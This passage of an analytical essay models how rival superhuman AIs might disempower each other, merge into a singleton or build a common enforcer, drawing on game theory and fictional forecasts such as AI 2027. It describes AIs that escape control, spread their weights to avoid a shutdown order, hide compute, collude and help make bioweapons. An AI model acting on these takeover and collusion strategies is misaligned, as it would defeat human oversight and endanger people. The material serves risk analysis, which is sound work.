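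He still thinks gradual progress could end in dominance if enough of it happens in one place. He thinks a single corporation that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. It could lose money by refusing to sell its inventions, and competitors that did sell theirs might outgrow it. But it could also attract the best staff and investors, or lobby for regulations that kept competitors out. It could avoid some of the losses from secrecy by selling the use of an AI without revealing how it works.

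The corporation might not have to fight a government either. Kokotajlo imagines AIs taking over the company that built them, and the company then gaining control of a government through lobbying, activism and some illegal methods. Another participant in the reading-group discussion had cited the conquests of Mexico and Peru by Cortés and Pizarro, who each began with a few hundred men. Others objected that the conquests owed much to disease and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could also recruit allies, perhaps by advising one side in a human war. Recruiting allies makes control by a small group more plausible, but the strategy depends on the allies failing to see what will happen to them afterwards.

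### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the question as a race between a leader preparing an attack and a follower preparing a defence. They define an attack as any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence. The follower survives only if its defence is ready before the leader's attack.

The model uses four lengths of time. Takeoff time runs from an AI's creation until it is acting on its own and able to prepare an attack or defence. Lag time is the delay between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's. Attack time and defence time are how long each preparation takes after takeoff. If the leader's takeoff begins at time 0, the earliest possible attack comes at

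takeoff time + attack time,

and the follower's earliest possible defence comes at

lag time + takeoff time + defence time.

Both AIs have the same takeoff time, so it cancels out. The leader prevails if

attack time < lag time + defence time.

The follower therefore needs to prepare faster than the leader. If an attack and a defence each take ten days, any lag gives the leader victory.

Because takeoff time cancels out of the model, a fast takeoff does not by itself favour the leader. Nor does the leader benefit if most of the progress comes near the end, as in Bostrom's example of a six-month lead. The disagreement with Bostrom arises because an attack in the model either succeeds or fails completely, whatever the two sides' relative strength. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff could matter if greater capability made an attack more likely to succeed.

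They give two numerical examples, in which each time varies around an average according to a normal distribution.

| Mean lag | Mean attack time | Mean defence time | Probability that the leader prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | about 1 |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | about 0.003 |

If the unit is days, then on average the first leader can attack 57 days before its rival is ready, and the second is 12 days too late. These values are illustrative because no one knows the real ones, and changing them can change the results sharply. In the second example, raising the mean lag alone from 15 days to 30 raises the leader's chance of being able to attack in time from 0.3% to about 75%.

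Someone who cannot estimate the times can still reason about their order. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. In another of the paper's examples, a person expects lags of months and attacks and defences that take days. They assign a 92% probability to the orders that guarantee victory, so by their estimate the leader has at least a 92% chance of winning.

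An AI that could win might still not attack. If victory is worth 1, peace 0.5 and a failed attack 0, an AI that maximises expected value will attack when its chance of winning is above 50%. If failure is worth 0.4 because the rival cannot retaliate much, it will attack when its chance is above about 17%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that a leader will nearly always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

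Uncertainty about who is ahead makes an attack less attractive. A follower that attacks a leader preparing its defences succeeds only if

attack time + lag time < defence time,

and the leader may strike while the follower is unprotected. An AI that does not know its position has to take this risk into account. Additional rivals also help, because the leader needs to defeat all of them. With an independent 90% chance against each of five rivals, it has only a 59% chance of beating them all, even before they form a coalition.

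Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave bargaining out of the model and justify this partly by the commitment problem. They allow that large gains from trade might sometimes give the leader a reason to keep an agreement. The model therefore shows more clearly when a leader could eliminate its rivals than whether it would want to.

### Would one attack be enough?

The case for dominance depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack disempowers a rival for good. A real attack might destroy only some of the rival's data centres, or miss copies of the AI hidden elsewhere. The leader would then face a weakened rival that knew its intentions.

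It would also struggle to know in advance whether the attack would work. Discussing the use of AI to disarm a nuclear power, guests on a podcast hosted by Luisa Rodriguez argue that near-certainty is extremely hard to achieve because no one can test a first strike or a malware campaign against the real target. They regard the digital networks that connect leaders to their weapons as more vulnerable than command bunkers 700 metres underground. Even so, a strike that disabled 95% of an arsenal of 200 weapons would leave ten.

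This is a serious problem for an AI trying to defeat a nuclear-armed state. It is less serious for one trying only to disable another AI, if that AI cannot retaliate with anything as destructive as nuclear weapons. A superhuman system might also build accurate simulations of its target, though it could not be sure that they included every defence.

But an attack does not have to be final to lead to dominance. In the example where the leader has a 0.3% chance of winning, sabotage that delays the follower by 15 days raises that chance to 75%. The leader could use the extra time to prepare a more thorough attack. Several limited attacks might together make the leader dominant, provided the follower did not learn enough from the early ones to defend itself or find allies.

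### Attack and defence in cyber conflict

An AI that broke into a rival laboratory could shut down its computers and delete the rival model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. It could also plant small faults in the code or weights that degraded the rival without revealing the intrusion. Whether such attacks could produce a singleton depends on how long attack takes compared with defence.

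Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect defence to take longer than attack. They draw on cybersecurity research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. If each side finds one flaw in a system with many, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker can use the flaw that the defender missed. The advantage may move to the defender as both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe described this pattern in 2019.

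A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability f. The attacker then expects to find

100 × f × (1 − f)

flaws that the defender has not fixed. At f = 0.01, that is about one. It rises to 25 at f = 0.5, then falls back to about one at f = 0.99 and to 0.1 at f = 0.999. Better tools for finding flaws could thus make systems less secure for a while before making them more secure.

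An AI that was far ahead would have better tools than its rival. If the follower's code had 100 flaws and the leader found them all, the leader would have ten to exploit if the follower had found 90, but only one if it had found 99. The follower's own thoroughness matters most at this stage, and full access to its own code helps. It could also move its most important systems off the internet. But it has to fix the flaws without breaking anything, and the attacker may need only one.

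Millidge thinks defence generally has the advantage in cyber conflict, especially if AI security engineers are helping, but he suspects that a fully self-improved superintelligence would be very powerful at attack. Both can be true, because current experience comes from attackers and defenders who are much closer in ability than a superintelligence and its targets would be.

Isolation from the internet could help the follower even if it slowed both sides equally. Suppose the follower is 8 days behind, an attack takes 10 days to prepare and a defence takes 5. The leader can attack on day 10, before the follower completes its defence on day 13. If isolation doubles both preparation times but leaves the lag at 8 days, the follower completes its defence on day 18, two days before the leader can attack. In general, slower preparation makes a head start of a given length less useful, as long as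 an attack still takes longer to prepare than a defence.

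## The case that rival AIs merge or build a common enforcer

A world with several rival AIs could also end in a singleton without any of them defeating the others. The rivals might agree to hand their resources to one new system, which would either pursue a mixture of their goals or enforce a division of resources among them. If they completed the handover, none could profit from breaking the agreement later, which would solve the commitment problem.

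### From trading to merging

In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to negotiate and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on agency costs, the losses that arise when managers and employees pursue their own interests instead of the owners'.

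Two AIs would have the same choice, but Dai thinks merging might suit them much better. By merging, he means creating a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions (numerical measures of how much each values every outcome) and transferring all their information and property to it. A company has to supervise its staff for as long as it exists, whereas the two AIs would need to check the new one only while building it. Dai thinks this check would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

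Dai concludes that any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into a singleton to get the most out of cooperation. Minds that could not merge but could modify themselves might all adopt the same combined goal instead. A third party would have to confirm that they had really changed, so he suspects the process might stop at two blocs, when no third party would be left. His argument that the last two blocs could merge therefore depends on them building something new under joint supervision.

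Dai returned to the subject in 2019 with *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, which argues that AIs will probably coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people do. Merged AIs, he argues, would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people could not rely on those laws to protect them too. The ability to merge would also be a competitive advantage, which some safety measures might remove. For example, an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that does not, because the merged AI could not both accept and refuse human control.

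### How a merger would work

A and B would first agree on a design for the new AI, including how much weight to give each one's goals. They would build it where both could watch, then transfer their computers, factories and weapons to it a little at a time, and finally shut themselves down. Ideally, a party that broke the agreement at any stage would only help its opponent.

The gradual transfer of computing power to the successor is the main deterrent to breaking the agreement. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which American and Chinese AIs design a common successor, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) consider what happens if one side defects when the replacement is 30% complete. Suppose each side began with 100 units of computing power. The defector now controls only 70 of its own units. The successor controls the other 30 and would fight alongside the opponent's 100, so the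 defector would face odds of 130 to 70, compared with even odds before the transfer began.

A stronger party takes longer to bind. If A starts with 200 units and B with 100, A outmatches everyone else combined until it has handed over 50 units. Until then, B has to rely on something else for protection, such as A's wish to avoid losses in a war.

An AI that delayed its own shutdown in the last stage would outlive its rival, but by then it would have little left to fight with. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that each side will also hide some computers, but estimate that a cluster with 5% of the original computing power could do research only about 5% as fast. The successor would also hunt for hidden clusters.

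The design is harder to secure. Both parties must be able to give an AI the goals they agreed on and confirm that it has them, which is the alignment problem people now face with their own systems. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect that solving this problem will make such treaties possible, since a method that can align an AI with its developer's specification could also align it with a treaty. But if one AI is better at this than the other, it might hide a flaw in the successor that the other could not find, and later use that flaw to take control.

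### What the merged agent would maximise

In the simplest version, the merged agent maximises

w × UA + (1 − w) × UB,

where UA and UB are the two utility functions and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on A's. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, describe the standard justification for this rule, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Call a policy Pareto-optimal if no alternative would make one party better off without making the other worse off. If the parties agree on how likely each policy is to produce each outcome, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a sum of this form for some value of w.

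The theorem does not determine the value of w. A utility function has no natural unit, so A could multiply all its utilities by 100 without changing its own behavior, but the merged agent would then act almost entirely for A unless the parties reduced w to compensate. A weight is therefore meaningful only once the parties have a common scale.

The result also depends on the shape of the utility functions. Suppose A wants paperclips, B wants staples, and a unit of metal makes one of either. If each values every additional unit of its product as much as the last, a merged agent that gives A's goal a weight of 0.51 will make only paperclips. With equal weights, the merged agent is indifferent among all mixtures, so A and B would need a tie-breaking rule. If a new process later made paperclips require slightly less metal than staples, the merged agent would again make only paperclips, even with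 equal weights.

Weights work more smoothly when each further unit matters less. If both parties value metal by its logarithm and A's goal receives a share x, the merged agent maximises

w log x + (1 − w) log(1 − x).

The maximum is at x = w, so a weight of 0.6 gives A's goal 60% of the metal.

The parties could choose w by using Nash's rule to pick an outcome and then finding the weights that produce it. The threat of war would then affect the terms of the merger, which gives each party an incentive to build weapons as bargaining chips. A and B might foresee this arms race and merge before it began, with weights that reflected who would have won it. But each would have to judge the other's potential strength, and a party might have to reveal a secret weapon to get credit for it, which could make the weapon useless.

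### When the parties have different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem applies to parties that have the same beliefs about the world. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, works out what changes when their beliefs differ.

In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Neither cares about the colour, but both prefer the second policy because it is effectively a bet that each expects to win.

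No fixed weight can produce that policy. If the weight on Alice's utility is above 2/3, the robot always gives her the whole cake, and if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits it. Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal agent must instead adjust the weights as it learns. After it makes a set of observations o, the weights on A's and B's utilities are in the ratio

w × PA(o) : (1 − w) × PB(o),

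where PA(o) and PB(o) are the probabilities that A and B had given to those observations. The agent also has to use each party's own beliefs when it estimates how well an action will serve that party.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the total weight, which is more than 2/3, so she gets the whole cake.

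Over time, even a small difference in accuracy can shift the weights a lot. Suppose A puts a probability of 60% on each of a long series of independent events, B puts 50% on each, and A is right. If 60 of the first 100 events happen, A's share of the weight rises from 50% to about 88%. If 120 of the first 200 happen, it reaches about 98%. A merged agent could end up serving the better forecaster almost exclusively, even though both parties had thought the terms were good.

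In 2008, Dai proposed that the merged agent average the parties' beliefs as well as their utilities. With equal weights, the robot would then assign red and green equal probability and split the cake whatever it saw, so Alice and Bob would each give up 7 points of expected value. Dai later suggested setting Critch's problem aside by assuming AIs would use decision procedures that still work after a merger. He suspected that one existing theory met this condition, but said he had not thought about it much.

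Critch lists several problems his result does not solve. A policy that maximises A's utility and ignores B is also Pareto-optimal, so the parties still have to bargain over the starting weights. Each may exaggerate what it could get without a deal. The result also assumes that both know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If B had evidence that A lacked, A might give up some of its weight in exchange for that evidence.

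Critch and Russell add that the parties must remain willing to uphold the contract once they know who has won its bets. A completed merger avoids this problem because the loser no longer exists as a separate agent. But a loser that has kept an army has the same reason to attack as one that lost a coin toss for the whole prize.

### Do AIs coordinate more easily than people?

Dai's forecast depends on AIs being better than people at making and keeping agreements. Some readers of his 2019 post doubted this, arguing that people often fail to cooperate because they cannot agree on how to divide the gains, and that AIs would face the same difficulty. Dai replied that enforcement is usually the bigger obstacle. He gave the example of large companies, which waste effort on monitoring, political infighting and red tape because nobody could enforce an agreement to stop.

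Dai also gave a military version of the coin-toss problem. Country A has a 0.9 probability of conquering country B, and the two agree to roll a ten-sided die instead of fighting. If A loses, it attacks anyway, which raises B's overall chance of defeat to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. A merger would remove the danger by leaving A with nothing to fight with. The example supports Dai's view of what prevents deals between people, but it supports his forecast only if AIs can complete a merger.

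Merging seems to require goals that the parties can identify and combine. But a neural network's goals may be tangled up with everything else it has learned, so that no separate part of the network encodes a utility function. Dai thinks the AIs could isolate the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes and build an agent that maximised a weighted average of those parts' outputs, without writing their goals down as formulas. If some AIs could not do this, others that were nearly as intelligent and had separable goals might outcompete them by merging.

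He has a more general argument that does not depend on utility functions. AI designers can explore many more kinds of mind than evolution did. Some of these minds will be much better at coordinating than people are, and designers will look for them because coordination is useful.

These arguments from competition depend on time and variety, so they are more convincing for thousands of AIs over several decades than for two or three systems that become superhuman within months of each other and have to negotiate with the minds they already have. Cooperation is also not always an advantage, since evolution can favour organisms that benefit from others' cooperation without contributing. Dai answers that he means cooperation with some mechanism for making it mutual, which is fair but assumes that AIs will have such a mechanism.

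Some features of AI could make agreements harder to keep. A program that breaks a promise might be harder for the police to find than a person, because it might copy itself to computers anywhere in the world. AIs may also have a much wider range of goals than people, which would make it harder for them to predict one another. Dai's general argument does not directly address hidden copies. A better answer is that hidden copies can do little without hardware, as Kokotajlo and colleagues assume. That answer works well if power depends on large data centres, but less well if a few copies could help someone make a biological weapon.

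The ability to coordinate may also improve gradually. Power would then concentrate more slowly, and people might notice the harm and slow the process down. They might also hand over control of the world while AIs coordinate only modestly better than people do. The AIs would then still rely on laws, compromise and trade. This possibility is a good reason to doubt a sudden merger, although gradual improvement could still lead to a merger eventually.

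Historical evidence partly supports each side. Farming societies could raise armies from many villages to punish hunter-gatherers who had raided one of them. European states divided up much of Africa with little fighting among themselves, while competing fiercely elsewhere. These more capable groups coordinated on a larger scale, but they also continued to fight one another.

### A fictional settlement among three AIs

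AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario that follows rival AIs from a race to a settlement. It shares some characters with *AI 2027*, another scenario by the same group.

In the scenario, three AIs matter by the end of 2027. Elara-3 serves the United States government, and its developers have mostly succeeded in giving it the goals they intended. Agent-4, built by another American company, and Deep-2, a Chinese system, secretly have goals of their own. Agent-4 let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and formed an alliance with Deep-2's predecessor. The two mixed hundreds of thousands of their copies together throughout the Chinese company's operations, which the scenario compares to a corporate merger. Neither can seize power alone, so each has a reason to keep cooperating.

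When the American government orders Agent-4's shutdown, Agent-4 spreads its weights across the internet, and more than a dozen countries begin to use it. Agent-4 and Deep-2 gain control of many weapons, and Agent-4 helps terrorist groups make dangerous viruses. The two AIs still put their chance of taking over at only 10%, and they expect to lose ground because the United States has far more computing power for improving Elara-3. They therefore offer Elara-3 a deal in which they leave Earth alone and the three AIs divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies.

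Promises would not be enough to secure this bargain, because Elara-3 might soon become strong enough to defeat the other two AIs easily or, less probably, the other two might acquire a decisive weapon first. The three AIs therefore design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce both a public arms-control treaty and the division of space. They are fairly but not completely certain that it has the goals they intended.

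Unlike a merger, a common enforcer like Consensus-1 allows its makers to survive with their own goals. Consensus-1's makers, Agent-4 and Deep-2, eventually leave Earth to use their shares. The outcome is still a singleton in Bostrom's sense if Consensus-1 can stop anyone from overturning the agreement.

Consensus-1 must run on most of the world's AI chips to have that much power. The parties must make new chips that can run nothing else, which they expect to take nearly a year. For the first few months, they shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new model. Intelligence agencies try to keep undeclared computing below 5% of the total, and the United States uses mass surveillance to check that Agent-4 is not making more biological weapons. AI companies ration their services, and the economy is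 in disarray. Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips by the end of 2028, and a speed limit then replaces the ban on AI development.

The freeze on AI research prevents cheating and also keeps the balance of power roughly where it was when the parties made the deal. If Elara-3 kept improving, the challengers' chance of winning would fall from 10% towards zero, and the United States would have less and less reason to let them keep 75% of space. The freeze is feasible in the scenario only because people had already invested in ways to verify it.

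### Why would the stronger side accept a quarter?

The basic model makes this division look strange. Treat Agent-4 and Deep-2 as one party that would win a war with a probability of 0.1, which leaves the American side with a probability of 0.9. Suppose the American side values every unit of space equally, and that war would cost it c, measured as a fraction of the whole prize. It expects 0.9 − c from fighting, so it accepts 25% only if

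0.25 ≥ 0.9 − c, or c ≥ 0.65.

To accept the deal, the American side would have to consider a war at least as bad as losing 65% of the available universe. If c, its loss from war as a share of that universe, were exactly 0.65, it would gain nothing from the deal, and the challengers would get all the benefit of avoiding war. For Nash's rule to give the challengers 75%, c would have to be at least 1.3, which would make war worse for the American side than giving up all of space.

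AI Futures Project acknowledges that the challengers ask for more than their strength justifies, and offers two explanations. Elara-3 wants to avoid the death and destruction of a war. It is also risk-averse, like the people it represents, while Agent-4 and Deep-2 are closer to risk-neutral.

Risk aversion explains much of the challengers' 75% share. Suppose the American side values resources by their logarithm, as in the earlier example with 10^10 units of which the loser keeps one. War is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to it, the same as a guaranteed tenth of the prize, so it would accept any share above a tenth even if war did no damage. If the challengers value every unit equally, Nash's rule gives them about 62%. For them to get 75%, the American side would also have to consider the war as bad as losing about four-fifths of whatever resources it ended up with. That is a large loss, but not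 an absurd one for a war with biological weapons.

The challengers' threat to fight is credible even though they would probably lose, because fighting now gives them an expected 10% of the prize and waiting would give them less. But since they expect only 10% from fighting, they should accept far less than 75%. An offer of 15% would still be better for them than war, and they should take it if Elara-3 could convince them that it would never offer more. Both sides would prefer a wide range of deals to war, and the one in the scenario is very good for the challengers.

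Kokotajlo calls the scenario's pattern of events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won, or there might have been a world war. He still takes the story seriously because similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises, in which people act out an AI crisis. These exercises are limited evidence because they rely on people imagining what AIs would do.

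### The treaty in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings, and an AI called Consensus-1 appears in both. In one, the American and Chinese AIs have each escaped human control, and they merge when Consensus-1 replaces them and pursues a compromise between their goals. In the other, the American AI is loyal to its makers, and Consensus-1 is a common enforcer. The stronger American side gets most of the resources in space, which is closer to what the basic model predicts than the 50/25/25 split is.

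The loyal American AI and its Chinese rival also want different things. The Chinese AI cares little about Earth and would let the American one overthrow China's government in return for an extra few percent of outer space. Like Bill and Jack in Nash's example, each can give up something the other values more.

Consensus-1's reappearance in the 2026 scenario is not independent evidence that rivals would build a common enforcer, because the author took the idea from *AI 2027*. He tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it protected many nations' interests, but ran into problems with both. He does not know whether this was a failure of imagination or an interesting fact about the world. As AI Futures Project notes, a breakdown of the treaty and a world war were also plausible, and the author chose the ending in which the deal holds, largely because that ending was easier to model.

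## The case that evenly matched AIs still fight

Merging or building a common enforcer takes time, and rivals could go to war before they finish. Since war destroys things both sides want, anyone who expects it has to explain why the rivals wouldn't agree on a deal first. Fearon considers three obstacles: private information, commitment problems and indivisible prizes. He finds the last less convincing, and Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) treats it as another commitment problem, since a lottery could settle the dispute if the loser could be trusted to accept the result.

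Fearon and Powell wrote about states. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies similar ideas to AIs and adds that conflict can also arise when the parties bind themselves to incompatible demands. Goldstein's arguments concern war between people and AIs of roughly human ability, so only some of them carry over to two superhuman AIs. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) lists information asymmetries and commitment problems among seven risk factors for groups of interacting AIs.

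### Private information

Suppose A does not know how strong B is. A would win a war with probability 0.8 against a weak B and 0.4 against a strong one, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A weak B expects 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from war, and a strong B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A makes a single demand, and they fight if B refuses it.

The table shows what A gets, assuming that B accepts any offer at least as good as war.

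| | B is weak | B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A demands 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3, after a war |

If A thinks B is weak with probability q, demanding 0.9 is worth

0.9q + 0.3(1 − q),

which is more than 0.5 whenever q is above 1/3. At q = 0.4, A's overall chance of winning a war is 0.56, so the two sides are close to even. A still does slightly better on average by demanding 0.9, which is worth 0.54, although this leads to war 60% of the time. Powell calls this a risk-return trade-off. B is more likely to accept a generous offer, but A keeps less when it does.

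A strong B could announce its strength, but A would learn nothing from this, because a weak B would make the same announcement: a successful bluff would raise its share from 0.1 to 0.5. Once B has refused the demand for 0.9, A knows it faces a strong opponent and would rather accept half than fight for an expected 0.3. But if B expected A to back down, a weak B would refuse too, and A could never get 0.9 from any opponent.

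Disagreement about the odds can also leave no room for a deal. If A puts its own chance of winning at pA and B puts its own at pB, no division satisfies both when

pA + pB > 1 + cA + cB.

If two AIs each believed they had a 65% chance of winning a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, both would expect 0.55 from war. No deal could give them both that much, because their shares would add up to 1.1.

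Goldstein thinks this kind of disagreement is especially likely between people and AIs. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war, and there has never been a war between people and AIs to learn from. The two sides may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. People who think of AIs as obedient tools might put their own chance of victory at 100%.

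Two AIs would avoid some of these difficulties. They would run on similar hardware and be vulnerable to similar weapons, and neither is likely to dismiss an opponent for being an AI. They would still have no earlier war to learn from, and each would probably keep its best cyberweapons secret.

Private information is a better explanation for why wars start than for why they continue. Powell notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars begun between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually understood each other's strength well. A war between AIs might reveal each side's strength within hours. If both survived the opening attacks, they should find it easier to settle, but a decisive opening attack would destroy one side before they could.

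### Inspection and its limits

AIs might be able to prove things about themselves that people and states cannot. Clifton and colleagues suggest that an AI could copy itself and let its rival examine the copy. If a strong B could get a better offer by proving its strength, A could treat silence as a sign of weakness. With many possible levels of strength, this would lead to what economists call unravelling, in which the strongest would disclose first, then the next strongest would disclose to avoid being mistaken for something weaker, and so on.

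But disclosure can expose weaknesses or destroy the advantage it was meant to prove. Suppose B is strong because it has found a flaw in A's defences. If B reveals the flaw, A can repair it and raise its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6. B then expects only 0.3 from war, so A can demand 0.7 of the prize. If B keeps the secret, it can expect 0.5 whether A demands half the prize or starts a war by demanding 0.9. A strong B therefore has good reason to stay silent, and A can no longer assume that a silent B is weak.

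Clifton and colleagues describe two ways around this. Copies of the AIs could inspect one another in private and report only what their owners needed for a deal. Or B could disclose the flaw on condition that A had already committed not to use the information against B. If AIs can make both disclosure and promises conditional, some efficient agreement is always available to them. A failure to disclose would then mean that at least one of them was unable to set such conditions.

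Evenly matched AIs might still fight because they can't verify each other's willingness to fight. Early AIs might learn how to start destructive wars before they learn how to examine one another or design more transparent successors. Even if they knew how to build such successors, the work might take so long that an AI doing it would fall dangerously far behind. An extremely complex AI's willingness to fight might also be impossible to summarise, so a rival could discover it only by simulating a copy of that AI, which would take a lot of computation. The rival would also need to know that the copy matched the program that actually controlled the weapons.

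Inspection is a better reason to expect peace between mature AIs than between AIs that have just become superhuman. Newly superhuman rivals would have had less time to develop inspection methods, and their relative strength could be changing quickly.

### Shifting power

War can break out even when neither side has secrets. Suppose D is a declining power and R is a rising one. D would win a war now with probability 0.6, but its chance will soon fall to 0.2. The resources they both want are worth 1 in the present period and 10 in the future, and war destroys a tenth of that value. The winner of a war now takes what remains of both periods, so D expects

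0.6 × 0.9 × (1 + 10) = 5.94.

If D keeps the peace, R can give it at most 1 now, the full value of the present period. Later, R will need to offer D only what D could then get by fighting, which is 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8. Without binding promises, D can therefore expect at most 2.8 from peace, so it attacks.

This result does not depend much on how hard R bargains later. R would expect 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2 from a later war, so it would never let D have more than 2.8 of the future. Even if D got all 2.8, it would receive only 3.8 in total.

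Both sides would prefer a deal in which R gives D the whole present period and half the future. D would get 6 and R would get 5, whereas R expects only 3.96 from a war now. But R would later have to hand over 5 units when 1.8 would be enough to prevent an attack, so D can foresee that R will break the promise.

Powell finds large, rapid shifts in power behind several kinds of war that other researchers had treated separately. Speed matters because R can give D only so much at once. Suppose the future is instead divided into ten periods worth 1 each, and D's chance of winning falls by 0.04 per period until it reaches 0.2. What D expects to get from war falls from 5.94 to 5.04 over the first period, so R can prevent an attack by giving D 0.9 of what that period produces, and smaller amounts in later periods. In total, D receives 5.94, as much as it expected from war, and R keeps 5.06. D's chance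 of winning falls as far as before, but R never has to promise D anything it would later want to withhold.

### Why rapid AI progress makes this worse

Monteiro and Debs (2018) write in *An Economic Theory of War* that large, rapid economic shifts are exceedingly rare among states. Goldstein expects AI to shift power more often, because more data and computing power make AIs steadily better, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AIs may speed up the research that improves them. His argument concerns people, who would lose relative power because their own abilities would stay much the same.

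If two AIs both improve, the odds between them might stay the same. The danger is greatest when one is about to complete a much better version of itself and the other knows it cannot do the same in time. The second AI would then have a reason to fight while the two are still evenly matched and it has a good chance of winning.

D will attack over a smaller loss of power when the future is worth more relative to the present. In the two-period example, where the future is worth ten times as much as the present, D attacks if its chance of winning will fall by more than about five percentage points. If the future is worth 1,000 times as much, a fall of less than a tenth of a percentage point is enough. AIs that expected to divide the reachable universe would be in roughly this position, because nothing they could hand over today would compare with what they might lose later.

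D and R might still avoid war if R could slow its improvement, or could transfer a lasting source of power, such as chips or weapons, to D before the shift occurred. The two-period example rules out both options. It also assumes that D can start a war before R improves, which requires D to know roughly when the improvement is coming.

### Preventive attack

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine the same danger among states racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI). For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions made by people who favour a race: that the first state to build ASI would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If an American ASI could neutralise the nuclear weapons of China or Russia, those states would have a strong reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was complete.

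The attacker might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the conflict limited. It would only need to keep its own chance of winning a war from collapsing, which would not require conquering the United States. A preventive attack can therefore do much less harm than the war in the calculation above, although the attacker cannot be sure that its victim will limit its response too. Katzke and Futerman call such attacks preemptive, a word political scientists usually reserve for attacks on an enemy who seems about to strike.

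They identify three conditions under which a state might race without a serious risk of great-power war. Its rivals might not understand what ASI could do, but then they would not be racing to build it. The state might hide its progress, but a project that large would be very hard to conceal. Or its rivals might think they had a good chance of finishing first, which would require a race so close that no one could spare time for safety. Better security creates a further problem, because rivals who can no longer keep up by stealing the leader's work have more reason to attack.

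Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which states regularly resorted to direct military conflict after falling behind. This is limited evidence for the same reason that AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises are. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's two main causes of war, private information and commitment problems, to argue that there is a significant risk of war before any state builds ASI. It puts more weight on commitment problems.

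Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather show restraint if it were confident the others would too. Their argument depends heavily on ASI arriving suddenly. If ASI improved military power gradually, they expect other states could keep up with their own projects, and there would be no single moment after which resistance was hopeless.

### Striking first and standing guard

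Powell shows that a similar problem can arise without any long-term change in the balance of power. Suppose A and B are evenly matched and fighting over a prize worth 1. Each loses 0.1 in a war, but whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.7. Attacking first is therefore worth 0.6, so each prefers it to half the prize, even though both know that war leaves them with only 0.8 between them. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that a party that holds back gives its opponent the advantage of attacking first, which has the same effect as a large, rapid loss of power. In this example, its chance of winning would fall from 0.7 to 0.3. If war loses each side 0.1, an even split is stable only if the side that attacks first wins less than 60% of the time.

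Superhuman AIs that could disable each other through cyberattacks might often be above that threshold. Each could lower the other's chance of success by keeping some of its own computers offline, but only if it did so before the other decided to attack.

Some deals also change the balance of power. Israel fought for the Golan Heights in 1967. Whoever held them gained a military advantage, so neither side could safely concede them. Goldstein expects people and AIs to have similar disputes over off-switches and whether AIs may improve themselves. Letting an AI improve itself a little makes it a little stronger and better able to demand more. Two AIs dividing a supply of chips would have the same problem unless the division kept their relative strength unchanged.

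Powell points out that states may prefer war even to a stable peace if deterring an enemy indefinitely takes more resources than trying to eliminate it. Suppose the disputed resources produce 1 unit a year for 100 years, and two evenly matched AIs take half each. If each spends 0.15 a year on defence, it ends up with 35 units. If they fight and destroy a tenth of the resources, each has an even chance of getting the remaining 90 units, an expected 45 units, and the winner no longer needs to defend itself. Peace is better only if each spends less than 0.05 a year on defence. Both would do better still by disarming, but each would need to know that the other had done so.

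### Commitment races

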